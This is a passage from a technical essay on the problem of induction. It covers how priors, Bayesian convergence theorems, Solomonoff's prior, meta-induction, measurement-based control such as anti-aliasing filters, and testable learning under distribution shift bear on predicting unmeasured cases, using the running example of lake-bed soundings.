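An *uninformative* prior is meant to treat all possibilities alike, but the probabilities it assigns depend on how we describe those possibilities. Suppose the lake bed has regular ridges, somewhere between 10 and 100 metres apart. If every spacing in this range is equally probable, the probability that the ridges are less than 20 metres apart is 11 per cent. We could also describe the bed by the number of ridges per kilometre, which lies between 10 and 100. If every number in that range is equally probable, the probability of a spacing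 below 20 metres is 56 per cent. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, philosophers and statisticians have long given up the idea that a uniform distribution expresses ignorance objectively.

Laplace's problem also had two uniform priors, one over the drug's success rate and one over sequences of successes and failures. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, points out that statistical physics supports a uniform prior over patterns, which corresponds to the one over sequences. If each of 100 gas molecules is in the left or right half of a box, a uniform prior over the patterns of left and right gives a probability of about one in $10^{30}$ that all of them are on the left. A uniform prior over the number on the left gives 1 in 101, which is far too high for a real gas. For patients, the prior over success rates is more sensible. People can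 choose well between these priors because they already know something about gases and patients.

Lemm grants that a weak prior can work once somebody has narrowed down the hypotheses. After 1,000 patients, our choice of reasonable prior over the success rate hardly matters, because we had already assumed that a single rate applies to every patient. Without that link between patients, the 1,000 results would not affect the forecast for the next one.

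### Theorems about convergence

Suppose one doctor starts with Laplace's uniform prior, and a more sceptical one starts with a prior equivalent to having seen 20 successes and 80 failures. Before the trial, they put the probability of success at 0.50 and 0.20. After 700 successes in 1,000 patients, their forecasts are 0.70 and 0.65, and after 70,000 in 100,000 both are 0.70. If such agreement were guaranteed, nobody who could collect enough data would need to justify a prior.

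*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) discusses two general theorems of this kind. Joseph Doob proved in 1948 that a Bayesian who receives independent data from one fixed source can be certain of converging to the truth, except on a set of possible truths to which their prior gives probability zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree on which events have probability zero, both can be certain that their forecasts of the entire future will become almost identical.

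Neither theorem rules out a bad prior. A third doctor, whose prior is uniform over sequences, is certain that the share of successes will approach one half. The doctor with Laplace's prior gives that exact share probability zero. The two therefore disagree about what is possible, and the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins does not apply to them. After 1,000 successes in 1,000 patients, the doctor with Laplace's prior gives another success a probability of 0.999, while the third doctor still gives it 0.5. Doob's theorem does apply to the third doctor, but the exceptions it allows for this prior include every success rate other than one half.

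The theorems also give no limit on how long merging takes. Suppose one person gives "all emeralds are green" a probability of 0.9 and "all emeralds are grue" a probability of 0.1, and another person reverses these probabilities. They agree on what is possible, so their forecasts will eventually merge. But both hypotheses predict the same observations until 2100, so examining a million green emeralds before then will leave their disagreement unchanged.

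### Converging to the wrong answer

When a problem has only a few unknown numbers, as with the drug, convergence requires little more than a prior that does not exclude the neighbourhood of the truth. With infinitely many unknown numbers, this is not enough. Diaconis and Freedman describe an example that Freedman published in 1963, in which someone observes rolls of a die with infinitely many faces and estimates the probability of each face. The true distribution is geometric, meaning that each face is less probable than the one before by a fixed factor, and its parameter is 1/4. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution. Yet with probability 1, the observer becomes ever more certain of a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

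Freedman later showed that such failures occur for most combinations of a prior and a true distribution, in the topological sense of "most" used in Belot's results. As before, something can be common in this sense and still have probability zero. Bayesians could also reply that nobody would use Freedman's prior, because he designed it to fail. Diaconis and Freedman therefore examined a type of prior that a statistician had proposed for practical use.

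Suppose an echo sounder measures one depth many times, with errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative but whose distribution is otherwise unknown. The statistician S. R. Dalal suggested a Dirichlet prior, which spreads probability over all error distributions around a central one. If the central one is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve that allows frequent large errors, the method fails for some true error distributions with three peaks. The estimate keeps jumping between a value that is too high and one that is too low, however many readings there are, whereas the simple average of the readings would converge to the true depth.

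In these cases the method behaves almost as if the errors were known to follow the Cauchy distribution, so it favours the depth $\theta$ that minimises the average of $\ln(1 + (x - \theta)^2)$ over the readings $x$. Diaconis and Freedman explain the failure with errors that take only two values. If every reading is 2 metres too high or too low, equally often, this average is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ at the true depth, but only $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ at the two depths that are wrong by $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ metres. Each reading therefore raises the probability of a wrong depth relative to the true one by a factor of 1.25 on average. After 100 readings the combined factor is about five billion. Chance differences between the numbers of high and low readings determine which of the two wrong depths is more probable at any moment.

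Some priors avoid these failures. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998), each patient has an endless list of yes/no features, and the aim is to learn how the average response depends on them. The prior is a mixture of levels, and at level $k$ only the first $k$ features matter. If the responses at each level have standard normal priors, the learner converges to the truth for every possible function. Flat priors look more neutral because they favour no value over any other, but with them the learner usually fails to converge to the truth.

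Even a prior that leads to the right answer as data accumulate may give misleading margins of error. With few unknown numbers and enough data, Bayesian margins are about right whatever the true values are. *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* (Freedman, 1999) gives simple examples with infinitely many unknowns where they are not.

Diaconis and Freedman accept that a person with a sharply defined prior should use it and ignore failures to which it gives probability zero. But most statisticians know only roughly what they believe and choose the details of their priors for mathematical convenience. In problems with many unknowns, those details can matter however much data there is, so "the prior can swamp the data". Diaconis and Freedman recommend inventing data sets, computing the conclusions the prior would give for each, and revising the prior if those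 conclusions look unreasonable. This can reveal that someone does not really believe their prior, but it cannot show that the revised prior is true.

### Solomonoff's prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for all prediction problems, based on the idea that simple explanations deserve more belief. The prior is defined using a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, with each binary digit of its program chosen by a coin toss. The prior probability of a sequence is the probability that the computer's output begins with it. A program of $K$ binary digits has probability $2^{-K}$, so the sequences that short programs can produce are the most probable.

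This prior comes with a guarantee. Suppose some source produces the data, and its shortest program, which computes the probability of each next digit, has $K$ bits. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the source gives to a sequence $x$, and $M(x)$ the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives to it. Since the source's program is one of those that the coin tosses can produce, $M(x) \ge 2^{-K}\mu(x)$, and therefore

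$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; K - \log_2 \mu(x).$$

The left side is the learner's total *log-loss*, the sum of $-\log_2 p$ over all predictions, where $p$ is the probability the learner gave to the actual outcome. The term $-\log_2 \mu(x)$ is the log-loss of someone who knew the source from the start. The learner's total therefore exceeds that person's by at most $K$ bits, however long the sequence is. If a 1,000-bit program determines every digit, the learner will give the correct next digit a probability below one half at most 1,000 times.

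*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff's method as evidence that general learning is possible "assuming only some structure in the environment". But a guarantee of 1,000 bits is useful only to someone who makes many more than 1,000 yes/no predictions. Suppose the rower wants to predict whether the bed is rock or mud at each of the 196 untested positions. Giving both a probability of one half every time results in a total loss of only 196 bits, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the method will do better than guessing.

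The prior also depends on the computer. Let $U$ be an ordinary universal computer. We can build another, $V$, that reads the first digit of its program. If the digit is 0, $V$ prints a fixed list of depths that agrees with the rower's five soundings and includes a 40-metre pit at the 120-metre mark. If the digit is 1, $V$ runs the rest of the program on $U$. Under $V$'s prior, the list has a probability of at least one half before any measurement, and the five soundings make it almost certain. Yet every program for $U$ runs on $V$ with only one extra digit, so $V$'s guarantee is almost as good as $U$'s.

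Defenders reply that changing the computer adds at most a constant to the bound, the length of a program that lets the new computer simulate the old one. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, considers this constant small for most computers people would normally use. That is a fair answer when there is a lot of data, but the rower has only five soundings and would have to dismiss $V$ as artificial, which is the objection people make to "grue".

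No program can calculate the prior exactly, either, because no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever produce output. Bushnaq therefore limits the length, running time and memory of the programs. The learner's total loss is then at most that of any program within these limits, plus that program's length. This version is computable in principle, but with programs of 1,000 bits the learner would have to run $2^{1000}$ of them. It is also useful only if some efficient program predicts the data well. Bushnaq observes that such programs seem to exist for many real problems, but says he does not know why.

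### Neural networks when the inputs change

Bushnaq derives a similar guarantee for neural networks. Most guarantees for learning assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if, for instance, a program learns to recognise animals from outdoor photographs but then has to classify indoor ones. Solomonoff's bound doesn't need the assumption, because it holds for every sequence.

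The learner begins with a uniform prior over the network's weights within some range and updates it by Bayes' rule. Pick any setting of the weights, $w^*$, and find the fraction of all settings whose log-probabilities differ from those of $w^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$ bits on every possible input. Let $C$ be $-\log_2$ of that fraction. After $N$ predictions, the learner's expected total log-loss is at most

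$$C + N\varepsilon + \text{the expected total log-loss of } w^*.$$

If $C$ is 5,000 bits, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $N$ is 100,000, the learner loses at most 0.06 bits more per prediction than $w^*$, whatever the inputs and their order.

The bound limits the total over all predictions, so the learner might lose all 6,000 extra bits after the switch to indoor photographs. The settings that count towards $C$ must agree with $w^*$ on indoor photographs too, even if the learner has seen none. If many settings agree with $w^*$ on outdoor photographs but few of those also agree with it on indoor ones, $C$ is large. The bound therefore depends on whether the network's prior links the two kinds of photograph correctly. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate $C$ in practice. His proof also covers exact Bayesian updating, whereas engineers train networks by other methods.

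He also asks whether networks have nearly the same prior as a version of Solomonoff's method with limited computing power. He suspects that a learner based on programs can do about as well as one based on networks, given enough time and memory. He doubts that the reverse holds for networks in general, because some kinds of network cannot imitate a general-purpose computer.

### Are real data simple?

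A preference for simplicity is useful if real data tend to be simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that they do in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Nobody can calculate it in general, but any way of compressing the data gives an upper limit.

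A classifier that predicts better than guessing can be used to compress the labels it predicts. A million yes/no labels take a million bits to write down directly. If a classifier takes 10,000 bits to describe and its average log-loss on the labels is 0.5 bits, we can store the classifier and a code for the labels in about 510,000 bits. If the labels were chosen by a fair coin, the probability of saving at least $k$ bits is at most $2^{1-k}$, so it is unlikely that any classifier of this size has an average log-loss much below 0.99 bits. This is Goldblum and colleagues' version of the no-free-lunch theorem.

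Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables of data and on standard image collections, and used them to compress most sets of labels far below their original size. This let them reject the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random. They also turned tables about subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each quantity, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Although the pixels had no meaningful arrangement, the networks learned well enough that the researchers could prove useful limits on their errors. Language models, even with random weights, assigned higher probability to simpler sequences of numbers. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real problems share much of their structure, so one flexible learner with a bias toward simplicity can handle many of them.

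Wolpert had objected that earlier arguments from algorithmic information theory merely assume a particular prior. This objection has less force against Goldblum and colleagues, because they measured the compressibility of real labels. But their argument then depends on measurement. It is an inference from past data sets to the next one, like the inference from 299 lakes to another, and it relies on the next data set being similar.

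Compressing the measured cases also does not settle which simple rule holds for the unmeasured ones. Records of green emeralds compress equally well whether we call the emeralds green or grue. Solomonoff's prior does distinguish the two hypotheses. On an ordinary computer, the program for "grue" needs extra bits to specify the date and the change of colour, and 40 extra bits would make it about a trillion times less probable than "green" before any data are seen. This preference for "green" is sensible, but it comes from the choice of computer.

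### Weighting methods by their past success

We can also treat a prior as a way of dividing attention, without claiming that it is true. Grünwald's *Lucky Ockham* gives the example of two forecasters who each announce a probability of rain every day. Someone who knows nothing about weather can start with equal weights on both, update the weights by Bayes' rule, and announce the weighted average. Their total log-loss will exceed that of the better forecaster by at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, whatever the weather does. With unequal starting weights, there is still a guaranteed limit, which is below 1 bit if the better forecaster started with the larger weight and above 1 bit otherwise. Grünwald therefore describes the choice of weights as a matter of luck rather than belief.

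The philosopher Gerhard Schurz bases a response to Hume on guarantees of this kind, and *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) develops it further. His strategy, *meta-induction*, combines other prediction methods according to their past success. Simply copying the method that has done best so far would be unsafe. If two methods take turns in the lead, and whichever leads always errs on the next round, each may err only half the time, but a forecaster who copies the leader errs almost every time.

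A weighted average avoids this. Suppose $m$ methods each predict a number between 0 and 1 in every round, the outcome is 0 or 1, and the loss is the distance between prediction and outcome. The calculation for one standard weighting rule is as follows:

1. Give each method the weight $e^{-\eta S}$, where $S$ is its total loss so far and $\eta$ is a positive number chosen in advance. Predict the weighted average.
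2. The weights add up to $m$ at the start. After $n$ rounds, they add up to at least $e^{-\eta S_{\text{best}}}$, the weight of the best method.
3. If the weighted average has a loss of $\ell$ in some round, the sum of the weights falls to at most $e^{-\eta\ell + \eta^2/8}$ times its previous value. (This follows from a lemma by Hoeffding.)
4. Combining these limits, the total loss of the weighted average exceeds $S_{\text{best}}$ by at most $\ln m/\eta + n\eta/8$. This is smallest for $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln m/n}$.

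Dividing by the number of rounds gives

$$\text{average loss} - \text{average loss of the best method} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2n}}.$$

For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the right-hand side is 0.034. If the best method has an average loss of 0.20, the combination has an average loss of at most 0.234. The proof assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, so the result would hold even if an opponent chose them. But the theorem only guarantees results close to those of the best available method, which may be poor. If the best of the ten has an average loss of 0.50, the bound is 0.534.

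Wolpert accepts the mathematics but doubts that it justifies much of what scientists do, because they usually compare only a few theories and do not reconsider them after every observation. The formula supports this doubt. If we change the weights only once every 100 rounds, the 1,000 rounds count as only ten, and the limit rises from 0.034 to 0.34.

Wolpert also applies the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that meta-induction performs as well as any other method on average over all possible sequences. He sees no conflict with Schurz's guarantee, because the theorems compare two methods' separate averages, while the guarantee relates their losses on the same sequence. He also returns to cross-validation and notes that for every prior under which it does well, there is another under which its opposite does equally well.

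Schurz agrees with this last claim but replies that meta-induction is optimal only among methods whose predictions it can use. Once it can use the opposite strategy's predictions, it will approach that strategy's success wherever that strategy does best. He objects to averaging over all sequences because the uniform prior gives a total probability of zero to the infinite sequences on which meta-induction does better than inferior methods in the long run, although there are uncountably many of them and they are the ones on which intelligent prediction has a chance of success. In the short run, he considers a small extra loss acceptable in return for doing well in regular environments and avoiding large losses in others.

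Schurz's reply works for any particular rival, since adding a method barely raises the limit. Even with a million methods, the limit for 1,000 rounds is only 0.083. But we cannot add every possible method. If the pool contains all $2^n$ fixed sequences of predictions for $n$ rounds, the limit is about 0.59, which is worse than the loss of 0.50 from always predicting one half. Someone still has to choose a smaller pool, which plays the same role as a hypothesis class.

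Meta-induction also requires feedback after each round on whether the predictions were right. If nobody ever measures the depth at the 120-metre mark, a method's failure there does not affect its weight. Even with regular feedback, the guarantee covers only average loss over past rounds, so the method with the best record may still be wrong next time.

### Facts instead of rules

*A material dissolution of the problem of induction* (Norton, 2014) argues that particular facts about a subject justify inductive inferences, and that no universal rule does. For example, a few pure samples of bismuth are enough to establish the melting point of all bismuth, because samples of a chemical element generally melt at the same temperature. A few samples of wax would not establish the melting point of all wax, because waxes are mixtures whose composition varies. Both inferences have the form "these samples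 melt at this temperature, so all samples do", and only the facts about elements and mixtures explain why the first is better.

In his later book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton extends this criticism to probability. He argues that the basic rule of probabilistic accounts, that evidence supports hypotheses in the way probabilities describe, still needs justification, and he considers all the standard justifications circular. If he is right, Solomonoff's use of probabilities needs justification as well as his prior's choice of computer.

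Facts about chemical elements are themselves general claims that people inferred from limited evidence. On Norton's account, those inferences relied on further facts, which also needed support, so Hume's regress seems to return with facts in place of rules. Norton could reply that a fact justifies an inference whether or not anybody knows it. But then the chemist may make a good inference without being able to tell that it is good, and Lemm asked how people could find this out.

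Norton replies that the objection assumes a hierarchy in which observations come first and each layer of general facts must rest entirely on the layers below it. He argues that no such hierarchy can be sustained and that the facts of a mature science support one another. A thermometer reading supports a claim about bismuth, and facts about heat and materials support the use of the thermometer. Elsewhere he argues more modestly that if his theory fails to stop the regress, it "fares no worse" than other theories of induction.

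Mutual support can expose mistakes, since a wrong claim about heat would lead to conflicting measurements in many places. But it does not rule out a consistent set of beliefs that is wrong about unobserved cases. People who accepted "grue" and adjusted the rest of their science to match would find no conflict before 2100. Norton's modest defence is a reasonable reply to rival theories, but it leaves Hume's problem unsolved.

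Norton's account describes well how people often arrive at a prior for a particular problem. Loose sand slides when its slope exceeds roughly 0.7 metres per metre. Anyone who knows this has a smoothness bound for every lake bed of loose sand, without having sounded any. But to use the bound at the 120-metre mark, the rower must also know that the bed there is loose sand, which the five soundings do not establish.

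## Enforcing a prior at the time of measurement

People can try to make a prior true even if nobody can verify it for every input and no argument establishes it. Lemm proposed doing this each time someone measures a test case, and called it *a posteriori control* because it happens after training. The surveyor's lottery also made an assumption true, but it did so by determining where she measured, whereas Lemm's control acts on the readings she gets there.

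### Only the cases that occur

A lake has infinitely many exact positions, but people will only measure a finite number of them. *A priori information and a posteriori control* therefore suggests that the difficulty of measuring a prior may be artificial, because it arises in models that include far more test cases than anyone will meet. Only the cases that occur need a link to the training data.

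Lemm compares this with Vapnik's distinction between *induction*, where we infer a whole function, and *transduction*, where we infer only its outputs at a few given inputs. Someone who plans to drive posts into the lake bed at 80 and 120 metres has a transduction problem and needs to consider only two links instead of 196.

Having fewer links does not by itself help with verification, because checking each one still requires a measurement. In transduction the learner also knows beforehand which inputs matter. Lemm assumes the learner does not know this, so he builds the control into the measurement. A device that acts on its own readings needs to work only when someone takes a reading, whichever input is measured.

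### A rope of limited length

Suppose again that the prior is that every depth lies between 0 and 15 metres. A rower with a 15-metre rope can never record a greater depth, so the readings obey this prior without anyone checking every position. Lemm's own example is an instrument that can only produce values between $a$ and $b$. He considers this realistic because every real instrument has a limited scale.

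Over a 40-metre pit, the rower could write "no bottom" or "15 metres". Lemm's 1996 memo calls a filter passive if it works the first way and active if it works the second way. It also describes filters that act on objects instead of readings. If all the objects under study arrive in the same box, none is longer than the box. An active box cuts objects to size, whereas a passive box excludes any that are too long, so finding an object that fits may take a long time.

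Some controls change the quantity that people want to predict. The insurer in the discussion of random sampling could not compute an upper limit on its average claim, because a rare claim might be enormous. Suppose it writes a limit of 100,000 euros into every policy. If 1,000 claims then average 2,000 euros, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 3,900 euros, and so an upper limit of about 5,900 euros on the average claim. Customers may still suffer larger losses, but the insurer only needs to predict its own payments.

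If a value still falls outside the range, Lemm says that we must either adjust the bounds or replace the "malfunctioning" instrument. Adjusting the bounds treats the reading as evidence against the prior, but someone who always replaces the instrument will never find out if the prior was wrong about the lake.

### How averaging limits the slope

A limited range alone does not link the value at one input to the value at another. If all depths lie between 0 and 15 metres, a sounding of 7 metres does not narrow down the depth at the next position. The memo shows that a limited range does link values when the instrument also averages over neighbouring inputs, as real instruments do to some extent.

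Let the values of $h$ lie between $-B$ and $B$, and let the instrument report a weighted average around the position $x$, with weights that follow a normal distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$g(x) = \int h(u)\,\varphi_\sigma(u - x)\,du, \qquad \varphi_\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Moving the instrument changes the weights but not $h$. The slope of $g$ therefore depends only on how fast the weights change, which is $\frac{u-x}{\sigma^2}\varphi_\sigma(u-x)$. Since $|h|$ is never more than $B$,

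$$|g'(x)| \;\le\; \frac{B}{\sigma^2}\int |z|\,\varphi_\sigma(z)\,dz \;=\; \frac{B}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}.$$

The last step uses the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0, which is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. For $B = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the measured function $g$ satisfies the smoothness bound with $L \approx 8$, even though $h$ may jump everywhere. No smaller $L$ would work in general, because the slope of $g$ reaches $L$ where $h$ jumps from $-B$ to $B$.

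Lemm illustrates the effect with a random function whose values at different inputs are unrelated, but which becomes learnable after averaging. Suppose the lake's depth at each metre is an independent draw. This is a factorial prior, so one sounding doesn't help us predict another. But two averages taken $r$ metres apart include some of the same depths, so their correlation is about $e^{-r^2/(4\sigma^2)}$. For $\sigma = 10$ metres, it is 0.78 at a distance of 10 metres, 0.37 at 20 metres and 0.02 at 40 metres. We can therefore predict one average from another nearby, but we still can't predict any single depth. The averages also vary much less. If the depths have a standard deviation of 2 metres, the averages have one of about 0.34 metres.

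The link comes from this overlap, so it extends only about as far as the averaging does. Depths between 0 and 15 metres lie within 7.5 metres of the middle of the range, so $B = 7.5$. With $\sigma = 10$ metres, the slope limit is 0.6 metres per metre. If the readings are 7 metres at the 100-metre mark and 5 metres at the 140-metre mark, the reading at the 120-metre mark could still be anything from 0 to 15 metres. With $\sigma = 50$ metres, the limit falls to 0.12 and the reading must lie between 4.6 and 7.4 metres. But that instrument's average takes about two thirds of its weight from a 100-metre stretch, which is half the lake.

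An instrument with *input noise* has a weaker effect. It aims at $x$ but measures the exact value at a randomly shifted position. The mean of many such readings is again $g(x)$, so the slope limit applies to the mean, but single readings can still jump. Beside a cliff between depths of 2 and 12 metres, each reading is either 2 or 12.

Lemm suggests that this may explain why smoothness priors succeed, and the memo raises the question of whether it could partly explain why smoothness is so common in nature. It explains very little in the rower's case. If the weight on the rope averages over the bed with $\sigma = 5$ centimetres, the slope limit is about 120 metres per metre, whereas the steepest slope between the five soundings was 0.075. Nearly all the smoothness the rower relies on must therefore come from the lake bed. Lemm counts every process that leads to a result as part of the measurement,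 so one could include the currents that level the mud. But the claim would then be about the lake, and would need the same support as any other claim about it.

### Filtering before sampling

Engineers routinely enforce a similar prior when they record sound. A traditional digital telephone line measures the signal 8,000 times per second. At that rate, a tone of 5,000 hertz (cycles per second) can give the same measurements as one of 3,000 hertz. This is called *aliasing*. It is another case of Goodman's problem, because both tones fit all the data but differ between measurements.

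The remedy is an *anti-aliasing filter*, a circuit that removes high frequencies before anyone takes a sample. According to the *sampling theorem*, which Claude Shannon popularised in 1949, a signal $g$ with no frequencies at or above $W$ hertz is determined at every moment $t$ by $2W$ samples per second:

$$g(t) = \sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty} g\!\left(\frac{n}{2W}\right)\frac{\sin \pi(2Wt - n)}{\pi(2Wt - n)}.$$

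A rough count shows why $2W$ samples are enough. A signal that repeats every second is a sum of waves with 1, 2, 3 and so on cycles per second, each described by two numbers, its height and its timing. If the filter leaves only the waves below $W$, about $2W$ numbers remain unknown, and $2W$ samples can determine them. The filter puts the signal in a small hypothesis class, so nobody has to verify that the signal already belonged to it.

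The same filter would have distinguished the two lake beds in the discussion of Goodman. The term $10\sin^2(\pi(x-20)/40)$ equals a constant 5 metres minus a wave that repeats every 40 metres, and the soundings, also 40 metres apart, hit every wave at the same point. Soundings at that spacing are enough only if a filter first removes all waves of 80 metres or shorter. It would remove this wave and leave the constant, so every filtered sounding on the wavy bed would be 5 metres deeper than on the smooth one. The filter has to be applied before the soundings are taken, because if the rower has only the five exact soundings, no later averaging can tell the beds apart.

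Real systems achieve this only approximately. The theorem assumes infinitely many samples, and a perfect filter would have to respond to the signal's whole past and future. Engineers therefore sample faster than the theoretical minimum. A compact disc stores 44,100 samples per second for sounds up to about 20,000 hertz, where the minimum would be about 40,000.

### The costs of control

A prediction that relies on a filter is about the filtered quantity. Telephone users rarely mind losing the high frequencies, because they can understand speech without them, but lost detail matters more to a diver. Suppose the lake bed has ridges 20 metres apart that rise and fall by 5 metres around the mean depth. An instrument that averages with $\sigma = 10$ metres shows them as ripples of about 4 centimetres. We could try to recover the ridges by amplifying the ripples 140 times, but this would also turn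 a reading error of 10 centimetres into one of 14 metres.

The control must also still work when someone measures the test case. If the surveyor switches to an instrument that averages over a narrower stretch, the old slope limit no longer applies. Lemm concedes that measuring the measurement process is as difficult, or as impossible, as measuring the prior directly. To confirm that the instrument averages properly at every position, the surveyor would need exact depths around every position for comparison. The memo adds that people can recognise input noise only by using another instrument that has less of it.

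Trusting an instrument is still usually easier than trusting an untested lake bed. The memo argues that people can reasonably expect a device to work on the next task if it has often passed their tests. That is also a generalisation, which Hume would question. But a surveyor can test one instrument in a harbour of known depth, repair it if necessary, and then use it on many lakes. She can't test the lake bed at the 120-metre mark without going there.

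### Is learning partly tautological?

Lemm concludes that, during the actual measurements, people must enforce a rule that produces an output from the test input and the training data. This rule is the *predictive density* $p(y \mid x, D)$, the probability of output $y$ at input $x$ given the data $D$. Measuring a prior therefore means controlling the predicted outcomes directly, and he speaks of the "tautological character of learning".

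This description is right for some controls. In the example with $h(x_1) = 5$ and a difference of at most 2, we could build a device that moves every reading at $x_2$ into the range from 3 to 7. The prediction would then come true whatever the world was like. A device that always prints 6 would make an even more precise prediction come true. We would learn nothing about $x_2$ from either device.

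The averaging instrument also guarantees its prediction, but the prediction depends more on the depth of the lake. With $\sigma = 50$ metres, the instrument alone allowed any reading from 0 to 15 metres at the 120-metre mark. The two neighbouring readings narrowed this to between 4.6 and 7.4 metres, and a deeper lake would have given a different interval. The link between the readings is tautological in Lemm's sense because the instrument enforces it. The prediction also requires the values of the readings, which are information about the lake, so learning of this kind is only partly tautological.

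Lemm relates his view to constructivism, the idea that people construct their knowledge instead of finding it ready-made. He quotes the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who wrote in 1710 that the true is the same as the made. This fits the insurer's contract and also the memo's example of a person labelling pictures as chairs or other objects. The person's concept of a chair partly determines the correct answers, so a verbal description of that concept is useful prior information.

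But people did not make the lake bed, and they do not decide how a patient responds to a drug. Lemm himself noted in 1998 that the same device can be interpreted actively, as producing a value, or passively, as measuring a property of nature. Constructivism explains how people can know the part they control, but making the readings obey a prior does not help them learn about the rest.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

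If we can't make a test case satisfy a prior, we can still decline to make a prediction when the prior gives no clear answer. This is called *abstention*, and it is like recording "no bottom" when the rope is too short to reach it.

For example, suppose the shopper at the apple market still assumes that sweetness depends on at most one feature, and finds that a large firm red apple is sweet and a small firm green one is sour. Two functions fit, "red apples are sweet" and "large apples are sweet". Both predict that a large soft red apple is sweet and a small soft green one is sour, so the shopper makes those predictions. The functions disagree about small red apples and large green ones, so the shopper abstains on those. As long as the assumption is true, no prediction will be wrong.

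Abstention therefore still needs a prior to decide which new cases are familiar enough to answer. A program that answers only for combinations of symptoms in its training data does not need links between combinations. But in the earlier example, it would abstain on the 12 per cent of patients for whom it would have had to generalise.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) discusses a formal version called *PQ learning*. The learner receives training cases with their outputs and test cases without them. It returns a predictor and a region of inputs in which it will answer. Test cases that fall in this region and get a wrong answer must be rare. The region must also contain nearly all of the training distribution, because otherwise the learner could avoid errors by never answering. Even for rules that only require several features at once, such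 as "red, large and firm", a fast PQ learner would yield a fast algorithm for another learning problem that researchers believe has none.

### Testing a whole batch of cases

Klivans and colleagues propose accepting or rejecting the test distribution as a whole. They are motivated partly by programs for diagnosing skin cancer and pneumonia that work at one hospital and fail at another. In the tests described earlier, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan assumed that training and test cases come from the same distribution. In Klivans and colleagues' framework, *testable learning with distribution shift*, the test inputs may come from any distribution.

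The learner receives training cases whose inputs follow a known distribution, such as a normal distribution, and whose outputs follow some function in a given class. It also receives a sample of test inputs without outputs. It either rejects or returns a predictor, and must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- If it accepts, the predictor's error on the test distribution is at most $\varepsilon$.
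- If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The shopper could apply this to tomorrow's delivery by looking at the apples without tasting them. If at most 5 per cent are either small and red or large and green, the two remaining functions disagree about at most 5 per cent of the apples. The shopper can then accept the delivery and use either function. This method, called the *disagreement region* method, works efficiently for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the training distribution.

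The method can fail for other halfspaces. Suppose a patient is ill exactly when a test result $x$ exceeds 10, while in training $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. The learner will see only healthy patients and cannot locate the boundary. But if the average of $x^2$ among the new patients is about 1, as in training, then at most about 1 per cent of them can have a result above 10, whatever their distribution, so predicting that everyone is healthy is wrong for at most that share. If the average of $x^4$ also matches training, the limit falls to 0.03 per cent.

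Such averages are moments, and Klivans and colleagues use them for many other classes too. Their general algorithm rejects if the low-degree moments of the test inputs differ from those of the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training outputs and predicts with its sign. The method works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training distribution also nearly agree on the test distribution. The unknown function must lie everywhere between two polynomials that are close together on average over the training distribution, but it need not be a polynomial itself.

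For halfspaces and normally distributed training inputs with $d$ quantities, this algorithm takes at least about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ time. Combining it with the disagreement region reduces the exponent to a multiple of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, the exponent is about 5 instead of 10,000.

The guarantee takes more computing time for some classes. For monotone functions of $d$ yes/no features, Klivans and colleagues prove that the increase is as large as for Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tests, from roughly $2^{\sqrt d}$ to exponential in $d$. With 100 features, again ignoring constants, the time rises from about a thousand steps to $10^{30}$. Nobody has outputs for the test distribution here, so we can't check the predictor on fresh cases with known outputs, as we can in ordinary learning.

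Users may also get no prediction, because the learner only has to accept when the two input distributions are identical. It may reject a hospital whose patients are slightly older, even if the predictor would work perfectly there. It also tests patients as a batch, so it cannot test a patient who arrives alone, and its predictions may still be wrong for a few patients in an accepted batch.

The test can detect some shortcuts. In the earlier X-ray example, only some images from the first hospital carried the portable scanner's mark, while every image from the second did. Comparing averages would reveal this difference without any diagnoses from the second hospital. But if the two hospitals' images look alike and their doctors define pneumonia differently, the predictions may be wrong even though the inputs pass every test.

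Klivans and colleagues allow for such differences with a number $\lambda$, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any one function in the class achieves. If the best common rule is wrong for 3 per cent of patients at the first hospital and 5 per cent at the second, $\lambda$ is 8 per cent. Their error guarantee then becomes a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$, and they prove that no learner can avoid an error proportional to $\lambda$. Nobody can determine $\lambda$ from the new images alone, so the assumption that it is small is a prior about how the outputs at the two hospitals are related. Checking that prior requires diagnoses from the second hospital. If the hospital can provide them for 1,000 randomly chosen patients, a held-out test will estimate the predictor's error there directly.
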